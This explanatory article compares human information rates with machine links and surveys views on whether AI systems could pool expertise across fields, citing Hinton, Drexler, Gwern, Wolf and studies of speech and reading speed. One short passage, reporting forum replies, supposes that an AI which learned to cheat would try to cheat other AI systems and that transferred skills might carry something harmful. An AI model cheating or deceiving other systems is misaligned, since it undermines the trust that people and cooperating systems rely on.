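# Human communication speed and whether AI could pool expertise across disciplines

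## How people and language models acquire and pass on knowledge

People learn much of what they know from one another, chiefly through speech and text. Listening and reading take time, so each person masters only a small part of human knowledge, and a problem that spans two fields may require knowledge that no single specialist has. Large language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) also learn from text, but they process it much faster than people do, and engineers can copy a trained model. These differences are the basis for the suggestion that AI systems could combine expertise that is scattered among human specialists.

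In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) explains many features of human intelligence by three limits: a human life allows less than a million hours of experience, each person has one brain of fixed capacity, and nobody can transfer the contents of a brain directly to someone else. The last limit makes the other two harder to escape. Griffiths points out that if a tiger eats an intelligent system that has already sent its experience to another instance of itself, the loss may be small. A human hunter's knowledge is lost when he dies unless he has told or shown somebody.

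### Cumulative culture

People get round these limits by building on what earlier generations learned, a process called cumulative culture. The psychologist Michael Tomasello compared it to a ratchet, which turns one way and cannot slip back. Researchers have used the term loosely, and Mesoudi and Thornton (2018), in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, reduced the competing definitions to four core conditions: someone changes a behaviour or an artefact, others learn the changed version, it works better than the old one, and the sequence repeats, producing further improvements. Meerkat pups learn from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs supplied by experimenters, but this is not cumulative culture because no later meerkat improves on the practice.

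Over many generations, the process can produce skills that nobody could invent alone. Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Tomasello brought the idea to prominence in the 1990s. Boyd and Richerson gave the example of the !Kung San of the Kalahari, who need to know which plants are edible, how to find water and how to make arrow poison. The Inuit have the same human brain but inherit different knowledge, which lets them live on Arctic ice.

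Simple forms of cumulative culture occur in other animals. In one experiment that Mesoudi and Thornton review, a homing pigeon learned a route and then flew it with a naive partner. The experimenters repeatedly replaced the more experienced bird with a newcomer, for five "generations". The final routes were shorter than those of lone birds or unchanging pairs. Bumblebees can learn behaviour from one another that is too complex for a bee to work out alone, according to *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (2024). In the animal experiments that Mesoudi and Thornton reviewed, however, a single trait improved towards a fixed best value, whereas much of human culture has no such limit.

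Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*, tested how well people could pass on what they learned about video games through written advice. They arranged 80 people in ten chains of eight. Each person played ten unfamiliar games, with two lives per game, then edited the previous player's advice and handed it on. The first players completed almost 20 levels in all, and the total rose by about one and a half levels per generation, while the median message grew from two sentences to six. A separate group played alone with as many lives as they liked. In most games, the average chain reached the same highest level as the average lone player, in roughly the same number of lives, even though each person in the chain had only two lives and a few sentences of advice. However, these were small games whose useful rules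 fit into a paragraph.

### Teaching, writing, print and division of labour

Teaching helps because the teacher picks the examples. In Griffiths's account, this gives a learner with little time the best data available instead of data encountered by chance. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* (2024) cites supporting laboratory studies in which chains of people were more likely to improve an artefact over successive generations when they could use teaching or language.

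Speech reaches only people within earshot, who then have to remember what they heard. People were storing some information outside the brain in cave paintings at least 30,000 years ago. Writing, which *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* (2025) dates to about 5,000 years ago, let them store language as well. Bentley and O'Brien (2012), in *Cultural Evolutionary Tipping Points in the Storage and Transmission of Information*, count such external storage as the second great turning point in human culture, after language. A player of the board game Go, for example, can now study recorded games from before she was born, and so learn from more than one lifetime of play.

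Johannes Gutenberg's press, of around 1440, made copies cheap, though it did not shorten the time needed to read a book. *Historic trends in book production*, by the research group AI Impacts, finds that western European book output doubled every 104 years before the press and every 43 years after it. The size of the change is uncertain because the underlying figures come from *Charting the “Rise of the West”*, by the historians Buringh and Van Zanden (2009), who estimated the number of manuscripts from a sample and applied many corrections. In the Netherlands, the real price of a book fell about fivefold between 1460 and 1550. Buringh and Van Zanden think that lower prices and higher literacy probably drove the growth in output after 1450.

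Division of labour eases that shortage of time because each person has to learn only a part. Vinicius, Rizzo and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural evolution, social ratcheting and the evolution of human division of labour*, give the example of a space station, which requires space engineers and many other specialists who depend on one another. They also simulated the process with 300 agents in 15 groups. Agents met in pairs, and each contributed a tool from its own collection. Some pairs of tools produced a better one, and the largest advances required tools from two different lineages. When agents could remember any number of tools, technology reached stage 3 in 150 rounds if they did not share inventions with their neighbours, and stage 8 if they did. When agents shared inventions but could remember only eight tools each, some populations reached stage 12.

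Vinicius and colleagues interpret that last result as a trade-off between what an individual remembers and what the group can develop. The trade-off may be partly due to the model's rule that an agent with a full memory always discards its least useful tool, whereas people do not reliably forget what is least useful. Agents in the simulation can also meet easily, but an engineer who needs a physician's knowledge has to find a physician and talk, or spend years studying medicine. Some of the models that Mesoudi and Thornton review suggest that learning takes more effort as culture accumulates, because there is more to learn.

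### Bits and channel rate

Speech, text and computer links can be compared using a common unit, the bit. A bit is the information gained from learning which of two equally likely possibilities is true. Someone who tosses a fair coin and reports "heads" has passed on one bit. If a friend hides a ring in one of eight boxes, chosen at random, three yes-or-no questions are always enough to find it, since the first cuts eight boxes to four, the second cuts four to two and the third leaves one. Learning which box holds the ring therefore gives three bits. In general, identifying one of N equally likely possibilities takes log₂ N bits. When N is a power of two, this is the number of times one must halve N to reach one.

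Unequal odds lower the average information in an outcome, which is the sum of −p log₂ p over all the possibilities, where p is the probability of each. For a bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten, the average is about 0.47 bits, because most tosses land as the listener expected. Language is predictable too, so the word "time" adds almost no information after "once upon a".

The channel rate is the number of bits that reach the receiver, per second or per message. If the friend hides the ring again every two seconds and calls out the box each time, the rate is three bits per message, or 1.5 bits per second. Noise or inattention lowers the rate because some bits don't get through.

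Bits measure how much a message narrows down the possibilities, regardless of how important the message is. A random ten-digit telephone number carries about 33 bits, while the answer to whether a new drug works carries one bit if both answers were equally likely beforehand. Human speech or reading can therefore have a high measured bit rate and still teach very little.

### How a language model takes in text

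A language model is a neural network, a program that calculates an output from an input using a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights, which hold what the model has learned. The model reads and writes text in units called tokens, each a word or part of one. For instance, "unlockable" might be three tokens: "un", "lock" and "able".

Language models learn mostly by prediction. In *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025) describe how a model gets a stretch of text, predicts what is likely to follow, and adjusts its weights to reduce the difference between its prediction and the actual text. Predicting "morning" after "Good" requires little more than a record of which words tend to follow which. Predicting the next line of a chemistry textbook is much harder, and Lupyan and colleagues argue that a large enough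 model, trained on enough text, does it by learning a compressed model of the world that the text describes. Further training on examples of tasks, such as summarising a document, then makes the model useful for more than continuing text.

The changes to the weights last, but they happen slowly and require a great deal of text. In 2020 Griffiths noted that GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, had trained on over 400 billion tokens. If each token counts as a word, a person talking nonstop at 150 words a minute would need more than 5,000 years to say as much. In 2025 Lupyan and colleagues wrote that models still take in orders of magnitude more language than any person encounters.

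A model can also use text without learning it in this lasting sense. The context window is the text a model can take into account at one time. If a user pastes in a tenancy agreement and asks about clause nine, the model can use the agreement even though it never trained on it. When the session ends, the agreement drops out of the window and the model's weights are unchanged. Some chatbots appear to remember earlier conversations, typically because their software has saved notes as text and puts them back into the window the next time.

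### Copies, distillation and tacit knowledge

A copy of a model is a second set of the same weights, which the same program can run on another computer. Copying is exact because a computer stores each weight as a fixed string of binary digits and can check every digit of the copy against the original. The copy immediately has everything the original gained from training. Griffiths observes that language is the closest people come to copying information from brain to brain. A pupil still has to rebuild what the teacher knows.

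Copying a model reproduces only its weights exactly. The copy lacks whatever is in the original's context window unless someone sends that text too. Two copies may also answer the same question differently, because the software usually picks each token with some randomness. Copying also adds no new knowledge, so when two models have learned different things, copying either one doesn't give it what the other has learned.

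Distillation trains one system to imitate another's outputs and doesn't require access to the other's weights. A new examiner learns in much the same way when she marks a pile of essays, compares her marks with a senior colleague's and adjusts her marking until the two agree. She has then learned his standard only as far as those essays reveal it, and she may still misjudge a type of essay that wasn't in the pile.

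The senior examiner's standard might be tacit knowledge, which is skill or judgement that its holder cannot fully put into words. A baker can tell by the feel of the dough when to stop kneading. She can write down "until smooth and elastic", but a beginner who reads those words still needs practice. Something similar happened in the video games, where results varied widely between players in the same chain. Tessler and colleagues attributed this to differences in the players' existing skill, especially in games that required dexterity at the keyboard.

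People can nonetheless pass on more than they understand. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* covers some laboratory studies in which chains of participants improved an artefact just by copying the successful versions, without any accurate idea of why the improvements worked.

### Pooling and combining

Pooling means making knowledge held by separate people or systems available to one reasoner. The reasoner can then combine that knowledge, which means drawing a conclusion that needs two or more of the sources, but it may not do so.

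Suppose a library owns a botanical guide, which says that a certain flower grows only where the soil is rich in copper, and a traveller's memoir, which describes a hillside covered with that flower. The library has pooled the two books, but someone must still connect them to work out that the hillside is a place to look for copper. A person may well read both, years apart and with other things in mind, and never make the connection. A language model trained on both could also miss it, however fast it read them.

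Many inventions combine existing ones. Mesoudi and Thornton cite an analysis of patents by Youn and colleagues, which found that the share combining two or more existing patents has grown since 1870, and that such patents have become much more common than the rest. Patent records may not reflect how inventors came up with their ideas, but people were combining technologies before patent offices existed. Shipbuilders, for example, adapted the iron hinges of castle and cathedral doors to hang rudders.

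Some questions, however, have no answer in existing knowledge. In *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) give the example of the double-slit experiment, which helped to start quantum physics. They argue that an algorithm trained on everything humans knew before the experiment could not have predicted its result.

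## The main views on whether machines could pool expertise

People who expect AI systems to overcome the division of knowledge usually start by pointing out how slowly humans communicate. Others think AI systems will remain specialised, for some of the reasons that people specialise. A third group accepts that one model can hold knowledge from many fields and asks why this has led to so few discoveries. Much of the debate has taken place in interviews, blog posts and forum comments, often in direct reply to one another.

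### Machines could escape the human limit

Step by step, the optimistic argument goes like this:

1. Limited time, a brain of fixed size and slow communication prevent any one person from mastering more than a small part of human knowledge.
2. Some problems need knowledge from several fields. People deal with them by dividing the work and exchanging results through speech, text and institutions such as markets, which takes time and loses information.
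3. An AI system can learn from far more text than a person can read, and copies of a system can pass on what they have learned without putting it into words.
4. One AI system, or a group of copies, could therefore hold knowledge that is now scattered among many specialists.
5. A system that holds knowledge from several fields will find connections between them.
6. AI systems could therefore solve problems that span several fields faster than people do, including some that people would never solve.

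Steps 1 to 4 concern pooling. Step 5 gets from pooling to combining, and it needs support of its own.

The argument starts with the three limits that Griffiths describes, all of which AI developers can relax. They can buy more computers, collect or simulate more data, and copy what one system learns to another, so that a single system benefits from experience gathered in many places at once. AlphaGo, which beat one of the best human Go players, learned from several human lifetimes of simulated games.

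Some habits that seem essential to intelligence may only be ways of coping with human limits. A Rubik's cube can be solved from any position in 20 moves, but the shortest solutions follow no simple pattern, and computers store them in a gigantic table. The fastest human solvers memorise between a few dozen and a few hundred short sequences, work through stages such as completing one side, and take around 50 moves. Griffiths takes a similar view of teaching and language, which he thinks machines would need only if they could not share their experience directly. He also gives cases where machines, like people, have to learn from little data. Cosmologists, for example, have few observations, and faster copying would not give them more.

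#### Hinton's comparison

The best-known figures come from Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Steven Bartlett, which The Singju Post transcribed, Hinton estimated that a sentence carries perhaps 100 bits and that people are lucky to transfer 10 bits a second. He said copies of a neural network can exchange trillions of bits a second. At 10 bits a second, a person would need about 3,000 years to transfer one trillion bits.

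Hinton's method depends on the copies starting out identical. Suppose a certain weight is 2.4 in two copies of a model. One copy is trained on chemistry text and the other on law text. The chemistry training would raise the weight to 2.5, while the law training would leave it unchanged. The copies exchange their proposed changes, average them and both set the weight to 2.45. They do the same for every other weight, perhaps a trillion in all. Afterwards the copies are identical again, and each has gained something from text that only the other was trained on.

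Averaging works because a given weight does the same job in both copies, which is not true of connections in two brains. Hinton told Bartlett that seeing the strength of every connection in Bartlett's brain would not help him, because his own neurons work slightly differently and have different connections. In an abstract for an earlier lecture, *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton describes this as a trade-off. Digital computers use a lot of energy and need precise manufacture, but any of them can run exactly the same model. Hardware that exploited its own quirks, as a brain does, could use very little power, but its knowledge would be lost when it stopped working. A younger machine of this kind could learn only by imitating an older one's outputs, a process Hinton calls "slow and painful".

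Hinton's figures are illustrations rather than measurements. He told Bartlett that digital systems are billions of times better than people at sharing information, but the abstract for his lecture that month, on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, has "millions of times". In a separate interview, quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he explains that the larger numbers come from the size of the message, since copies with a trillion connections would exchange on the order of a trillion bits. This doesn't show how much of the message is new knowledge.

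Hinton also argues for step 5. He once asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, why a compost heap is like an atom bomb. Its answer was that both are chain reactions. A compost heap generates heat faster as it gets hotter, and a bomb produces neutrons faster as it produces more of them, though the two processes differ enormously in speed and energy. Hinton thinks training had already put this resemblance into the model's weights. By his estimate, the model has about a trillion connections to a person's 100 trillion, yet holds thousands of times more knowledge, which therefore has to be compressed. Storing the general idea of a chain reaction once, along with how particular cases differ, takes less room than storing every case separately. Hinton expects that this compression has given models many analogies that nobody has noticed.

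If Hinton is right, many of the connections between fields are already in the model's weights, and people only have to extract them. But his compost heap example is weak evidence for this. He named both things being compared in his question, so GPT-4 only had to supply the link, and it might have worked that out when he asked rather than during training.

#### Earlier versions and "Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right"

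In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed easy copying and memory sharing among the advantages of digital minds. *Living Together* (2017) puts the maximum rate at which people talk or read at 60 bits a second, and the rate between computers at gigabits (billions of bits) a second, about a hundred million times faster. It divides each system's computing power by its communication rate to get what it calls the embodiment factor. This is around 10 for a computer and around 10¹⁶ for a person, based on a guess that simulating a brain would take more than 10¹⁸ calculations a second. On these figures, a computer can share a large part of what it computes, while a person can share only a tiny fraction of what goes on in their head.

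The essay *Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right*, from the online forum LessWrong, applies the same reasoning to economics. It argues that people trade because they cannot share the contents of their minds. Learning takes years, explanations lose detail, and nobody can use their brain for law and medicine at the same time. Prices, contracts and property rights let people cooperate despite these limits. According to the essay, AI systems that could merge would have no more use for a market than the two halves of a brain do. When one system mastered contract law, it would send the relevant weights to the others "like copying a file", giving them years of experience in milliseconds.

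The author cites the AI systems people already use as evidence. A handful of general models are the best at almost every task that AI can do well, with a few exceptions such as Go. Every few months somebody announces a specialised system for medical diagnosis or legal reasoning that beats them, and a few months later the next general model overtakes it. The computer scientist Rich Sutton used the term "the bitter lesson" for a similar pattern, in which methods that exploit more computing power tend to beat methods that build in human expertise. The author also appeals to mathematical ideals such as Solomonoff induction, which makes predictions by considering every computer program that could have produced the data. Such an ideal system could absorb the abilities of any other, but no real computer can carry out the full calculation.

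The success of general models is good evidence that one set of weights can hold knowledge of many fields. It is weaker evidence that AI systems could transfer individual skills to one another, because general models got their breadth from training on an enormous amount of text, not from merging with specialist models.

*Mindmeld*, a short note, argues that whether cells, people or companies stay separate or join into something larger depends mainly on how fast and how exactly they can exchange information. Optical cables can carry 10 terabits (10 trillion bits) a second, but *Mindmeld* suggests this is probably far more than AI systems could use. They might be able to process only megabits (millions of bits) a second, and one system may need further training to make sense of another's internal states. Even one megabit a second, though, is 100,000 times Hinton's figure for people.

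The number of copies could also become very large. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply three yearly trends to get roughly a tenfold increase a year: computing hardware gets about 1.5 times better for the money, investment in it grows about 2.5 times, and improved algorithms let the same hardware do about three times as much. If the trends lasted ten years, then for each AI instance developers can run today, they could run more instances than there are people alive. Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, stress that each trend is uncertain and that more advanced systems may need much more computing power each. A population of that size could be a society of specialists rather than one merged mind.

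### Knowledge would stay divided

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic argument that nobody can gather all useful knowledge in one place. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he pointed out that much of this knowledge concerns particular times and places. One person knows that a machine is idle, and another knows that a ship is about to sail half-empty. These facts change constantly, so a central planner could not collect them in time. Prices let people act on them anyway. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers use less of it, although most of them do not know what caused the shortage.

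Hayek was arguing against central planning, but his point applies equally to a machine that has read every textbook. It would know a great deal about shipping but not that a particular ship is sailing half-empty this afternoon. *Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right* partly answers this objection by arguing that prices exist because information is spread out and hidden, whereas a unified intelligence could observe all of its own parts directly. That would help with facts the AI system's own parts had collected, but people would still hold many others.

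The essay was a reply to a tweet by Seb Krier, who works on AI policy. Krier criticised the idea of a single genius model that solves everything, pointing out that running a model costs money and that its context window is finite. He also thinks that people overrate individual intelligence, since most innovations come from cooperation within organisations and competition in markets. He expects most of the value of AI to come from products that adapt models to the needs of particular users. The essay's author replies that people collaborate because no one person can hold all the knowledge, so the history of human innovation does not show that minds without that limit would need to collaborate. The author adds that learning how to make a good product is a skill that a general AI system could acquire.

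Eric Drexler, an engineer who has written about AI and nanotechnology since the 1980s, expects AI models to specialise because of the cost of training. In *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025), he describes knowledge as a compact core of general principles surrounded by increasingly specialised branches. A single general model would have to hold all the branches. Training cost is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of training text, and developers get the best results by increasing both in proportion. A model ten times as large therefore costs about a hundred times as much to train. For the price of one model with 500 billion weights, a developer could train 100 models with 50 billion weights each. Together, the smaller models would have 5 trillion weights, ten times as many as the large one, and they would be cheaper to run.

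The gain would be smaller in practice if every specialist model first had to learn the same English, arithmetic and basic science. Drexler acknowledges that specialist models also need someone with expert knowledge to choose the training data and judge the results, and someone to coordinate them. He also concedes that training models on everything at once has proved unexpectedly powerful. But he thinks that AI assistance is reducing the work of training and coordinating specialists, and that large general models will increasingly act as coordinators, relying on specialists as an aircraft manufacturer relies on a chain of suppliers. One of his examples is Biomni, a system from a group at Stanford in which a language model directs 150 specialised biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. He has weaker evidence on how quickly companies are adopting such arrangements. He reproduces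 a summary written by an AI model, says that he has not checked it and asks readers not to cite its details.

A system like Biomni can pool expertise without merging minds. Drexler agrees with the merging camp that text is a poor way for models to communicate. He expects models to move to latent communication, in which they exchange internal numerical states.

#### The replies under the essay

Several people who commented on *Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right* doubted that AI systems could share skills as easily as files. One suggested that if AI systems learned on the job by adjusting their own weights, copies with different jobs would drift apart, and a change that helped one might no longer fit another. The only way to pass on a new skill might then be to clone the whole system that had learned it. Hinton's copies avoid this problem by averaging their changes as they go, before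 they can diverge.

Alternatively, the copies could keep their weights fixed and store what they learned as text in their context windows. One copy could then send its notes to another. The same commenter suspected that a skill might be hard to separate from everything else the first copy had learned, since its notes might use words in ways that the second copy would misread. Another pointed out that the receiving copy's window would eventually fill up. Lasting changes to the weights would avoid this limit but risk catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material erases what a model learned earlier.

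The essay's author thought that researchers would presumably overcome forgetting once they had found a good way for models to keep learning. The author also argued that a copy need not send everything it knows, because a summary is enough for most purposes and most experience compresses well. Most of what a worker knows is common to the profession, and an AI system would have it already. The rest is mainly knowledge of who the clients and colleagues are and what they want. The author infers that there is not much of this knowledge, because people become competent at most jobs within six months to three years.

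A commenter agreed that general models are the best at nearly everything, but not at everything at once, because each task needs its own material in the context window. The author replied that a system must always be told which job to do, but that this is different from giving it the experience to do the job. One machine could hold the experience for many jobs and switch between them. Someone else said that other copies of an AI system do not by default have private information, such as a company's internal documents or the notes one copy makes while working, so copies may have to deal with one another much as separate people do.

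The two sides came closest to agreeing on what would settle the matter. One commenter suggested that the answer depends on whether important new contexts appear at least as fast as a model's capacity to learn them grows, and guessed that they always will. The author accepted that possible contexts are unlimited but doubted that the ones that matter in ordinary jobs are, and neither had any measurements. The commenter who worried about copies diverging still expected AI systems to share skills much better than humans do, so the dispute is about how large the advantage is.

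A lack of trust may prevent AI systems from pooling expertise even if their weights are compatible. One reply compared a transferred skill to a software library, which is easy to copy but hard to fit into another program, and which may contain something harmful. Another warned that an AI system that learned to cheat would try to cheat other AI systems too. Copies of a single well-tested model would pose less risk to one another than systems from rival companies would.

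### Having the knowledge may not be enough

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, the host, Dwarkesh Patel, put a different problem to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. He said that language models had memorised more or less all of human knowledge but had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. He argued that even a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much would notice, for example, that two different things caused the same symptom, and would see a possible cure.

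Amodei replied that models did make ordinary connections, such as those needed to write a sonnet in the style of a novelist, but he thought they were not yet skilled enough for big discoveries. He said he didn't really have an answer for why their enormous knowledge had not already given them an advantage. He was most hopeful about biology, where discoveries depend on knowing many facts, and he thought models were close to being able to put such facts together.

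In February 2025 the economist Tyler Cowen returned to the question in Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question*. Two years earlier he had joked that the models probably had made such connections and that nobody had asked them. He now thought this less clear, and Patel said he had still not heard a good answer. AI systems have since helped make discoveries, including the faster methods of matrix multiplication that Genewein and colleagues mention, so Patel's premise is out of date. It is still worth asking why models that had read so much discovered so little for so long.

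#### Gwern's answer

In *LLM Daydreaming*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern suggests that language models lack the lasting memory that human researchers have. A model's weights are frozen once training ends, so it cannot build on what it worked out yesterday. Gwern compares this to anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new memories, and knows of no one with the condition who has produced a major new idea. This is weak evidence, because both such amnesia and major new ideas are rare.

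Chatbots also lack idle thought. People keep thinking about problems while doing something else, and a clever reply may come to them hours after a conversation has ended. Gwern guesses that the brain constantly tries out combinations of memories in the background and brings only the interesting ones to conscious attention. He bases this largely on his own experience, in which unexpected thoughts stop when he concentrates hard and return when he takes a break. A chatbot, by contrast, does nothing until someone prompts it, usually with a particular task.

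Gwern proposes a loop that would give a language model something like this background search. Software picks two pieces of text at random from a large store and prompts the model to find a non-obvious connection between them. A second prompt has the model act as a critic and score the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness. If the score is high enough, the software adds the idea to the store, where it can become half of a later pair. Applied to the library with the botanical guide and the traveller's memoir, the loop would sooner or later pair the copper-loving flower with the flower-covered hillside, even though nobody had asked about copper.

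The loop would have to get through many useless pairs first. A store of 10,000 passages contains about 50 million pairs, and ten times as many passages make about a hundred times as many pairs. Gwern thinks ideas that draw on three sources need not make the search much worse, because if the loop finds and stores a worthwhile link between two of them, it can later combine that link with the third. The loop would miss sets of three facts that are interesting only together, but he suspects that such cases are too rare to matter. Each stored link also creates new pairs to try. Gwern cites a simplified model by the economist Charles Jones in which recombining ideas produces a steady stream of innovations even though people find the easy ones first.

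Gwern estimates from the human case that background search might use up to 20 times as much computing as the useful work, and that a good version for language models might cost about 100 times as much per task as the model alone. Both figures are rough, untested guesses. He calls the extra expense a "daydreaming tax" and expects few users to pay it for an occasional insight. AI companies might pay it themselves and use the results to train cheaper models. Rivals would struggle to get the same ideas by distillation because they would not know which questions to ask the original model.

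The critic is probably the weakest part of the plan. Gwern relies on the fact that people often find it easier to recognise a good idea than to come up with one. But good ideas would be very rare in a random search, so even a reliable critic could let through far more bad ones than good. Suppose one pair in 100,000 yields something valuable and the critic wrongly approves one in 1,000 of the others. The store would then receive about 100 worthless ideas for every good one, and the system would combine them with everything else. Gwern recognises this danger and wonders whether the results would need outside review before they enter the store.

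#### Wolf's objection

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, thinks that models have been learning the wrong habits for discovery. He was a star pupil who could predict what his examiners would ask, but as a doctoral student he found that he was a mediocre researcher who could not invent anything that wasn't already in a book. His early 2025 essay *The Einstein AI model* compares language models to students of this kind. He describes what they do as "manifold filling", meaning that they fill the gaps between things people already know. Developers test them on hard questions with known answers and train them to be agreeable assistants, whereas Wolf thinks a scientific revolution requires someone to ask whether all the textbooks are wrong.

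He told Fortune (2025) that mastering Go is impressive, but that inventing it would be a bigger challenge. In science, the equivalent of inventing Go is asking a truly original question. In his essay, he predicts that AI models will soon produce at least one proof more elegant than those of the best mathematicians, but says this would not be the kind of breakthrough he has in mind.

Not all of Wolf's historical examples involved challenging accepted views. Copernicus contradicted what nearly every astronomer of his day believed. Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier proposed using CRISPR, which biologists already knew as part of the immune system of bacteria, to edit genes, and this left the earlier account intact. Much work across disciplines similarly finds new uses for accepted knowledge, and a system that doesn't tend to challenge accepted views might still be able to do it. Wolf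 doubts that models can do even this, since he also says they have produced no new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts.

Wolf proposes testing whether models generate the right questions about a recent discovery that is not in their training data. This would be a fairer test than Hinton's question about the compost heap, as long as the experimenters did not reveal which facts to connect. Wolf admits that a suitable discovery is hard to find, because developers train most models on nearly everything that people have written.

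### Where the views disagree

Much of the disagreement is about facts that researchers can investigate:

1. **How fast do people communicate, and is speed what holds them back?** Hinton's comparison matters most if a faster channel would let people achieve much more together. Hayek's local facts are often short and easy to state, but the person who needs them does not know whom to ask.
2. **Does the time needed to learn a field limit work across fields?** The optimistic argument assumes that specialists miss connections because they cannot master enough subjects. If teams of specialists already get round this well, machines have less to add.
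3. **Can models share what they have learned directly?** Hinton and the author of the essay on trade expect copies to exchange changes to their weights. The commenters doubt that this will work once copies have learned different things.
4. **Does a model that has read two fields connect them?** Hinton thinks that compression during training builds in many of the connections. Gwern thinks that finding them takes a costly search.
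5. **What have AI systems that read the scientific literature found across disciplines?** Patel's complaint was that they had found nothing, and the record since 2023 shows how far that has changed.
6. **How much depends on unwritten skill, experiments, checking and diversity of approach?** A model cannot read what nobody has written down. Drexler also expects models from different groups to catch one another's mistakes, which they could not do as well if they had all merged into one.

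## How fast people communicate, and whether speed is what holds them back

Most estimates of how fast people take in or give out information fall between 5 and 50 bits a second. These rates are all far below that of a computer link, so the exact figure matters less than whether people would learn or achieve much more if they could communicate faster.

### Speech in 17 languages

In *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019) measured how fast people speak 17 languages from Europe and Asia. They recorded 170 native speakers reading aloud 15 texts whose meaning was similar across languages. The speakers, who practised first, averaged 6.6 syllables a second, not counting pauses longer than 150 milliseconds.

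Coupé and colleagues then used separate collections of written text to estimate the information in a syllable. They calculated how uncertain each syllable is to someone who knows the previous syllable of the same word. The estimates ranged from 4.8 bits per syllable in Basque to 8 bits in Vietnamese.

Multiplying syllables per second by bits per syllable gives an average of about 39 bits a second. The languages differ less in this rate than in speed because people tend to speak faster when each syllable carries less information. At five bits a syllable, a speaker needs about eight syllables a second to reach 39 bits, while at eight bits about five are enough. Coupé and colleagues think speech that is both dense and fast would be hard to plan, pronounce and follow.

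Their method overstates how much a listener learns, since it ignores the earlier words, which often make the next one easy to guess.

### Ten bits a second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates the speed of human behaviour in general at about 10 bits a second. Zheng and Meister collected older studies and competition records and converted the results into bits, without doing new experiments (Neith, *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*).

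One example is a skilled typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information for a reader who has seen the preceding text, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits a second. Random letters would carry more information each, but typists copy them much more slowly.

Memory contests give similar results. A pack of 52 cards has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, so specifying one takes about 226 bits. The 2018 record holder memorised a pack's order in 12.74 seconds, or about 18 bits a second. In another contest, the record for memorising ones and zeros was 1,467 in five minutes, or about 5 bits a second.

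Slow hand movements do not explain these rates. In blindfold Rubik's cube contests, players memorize the cube before they start turning it. One record holder memorized the cube's position, which contains 65 bits of information, in about 5.5 seconds, a rate of about 12 bits a second.

The senses collect information far faster than people express it through behaviour. Zheng and Meister estimate that each light-detecting cone cell in the eye can transmit 270 bits a second, and an eye has about six million of them, so together they can transmit 1.6 billion bits a second. This is over 100 million times the rate of behaviour, and Zheng and Meister know of no convincing explanation for such a large gap.

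However, the rate for the eye includes every change in light that its cells can signal, while the rate for behaviour includes only differences that matter to the task. A typist who hits a key a millisecond late has still typed the same letter, so the delay isn't counted. Most of the billion bits are details such as the brightness of each point on the page, and few of them would be worth communicating.

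In the New York Times, Zimmer (2024) quotes Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, who objects that the rate would be vastly higher if it included the unconscious signals people use to stand and walk. He finds the argument convincing for conscious tasks, which include most teaching and discussion. Meister told Neith that unconscious processing might be faster in principle, but he had seen no evidence of anyone learning faster that way.

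### Why the figures differ

Zheng and Meister's survey includes two very different rates for speech. Coupé and colleagues estimated 39 bits a second, while the other figure, 13 bits a second, is based on a recommended pace of 160 words a minute for an instructional talk. Most of the difference probably comes from how much each method assumes the listener can predict. The 13-bit figure counts one bit a character, which assumes that the listener uses all the earlier text, while Coupé and colleagues' syllable method uses only part of the current word. Coupé and colleagues also left out the longer pauses, which raises their rate.

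| Activity | Calculation | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Reading aloud, 17 languages (Coupé and colleagues) | 6.6 syllables a second × about 6 bits | 39 |
| Memorising a pack of cards (Zheng and Meister) | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds | 18 |
| Listening to a talk in English (Zheng and Meister) | 160 words a minute × 5 characters × 1 bit | 13 |
| Typing English (Zheng and Meister) | 10 characters a second × 1 bit | 10 |
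| Memorising ones and zeros (Zheng and Meister) | 1,467 bits in 300 seconds | 5 |

Zheng and Meister say many of their numbers could be wrong by a factor of two either way. Hinton's figure of 10 bits a second for conversation is therefore reasonable, and replacing it with 39 would hardly affect his comparison with machines that exchange trillions of bits.

### Reading a thousand papers

In *How many words do we read per minute?*, Brysbaert (2019) combined 190 studies with a total of 18,573 participants. Adults reading English silently averaged 238 words a minute for non-fiction and 260 for fiction, which uses shorter words. Most adults read non-fiction at between 175 and 300 words a minute. The average for reading aloud was 183.

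Textbooks often give 300 words a minute as the normal speed for silent reading. Brysbaert traces this number to studies that mostly tested university students on short or easy passages. One influential table listed ten readers, apparently undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

An English word takes up about six characters, including the space after it, so someone reading 238 words a minute covers about 24 characters a second. At one bit per character, that is 24 bits a second. Zheng and Meister give a range of 28 to 45 bits a second for reading, which they get by multiplying the number of letters visible at each glance by the number of glances a second. Their range is equivalent to 280 to 450 words a minute, faster than most of the adults in Brysbaert's studies read.

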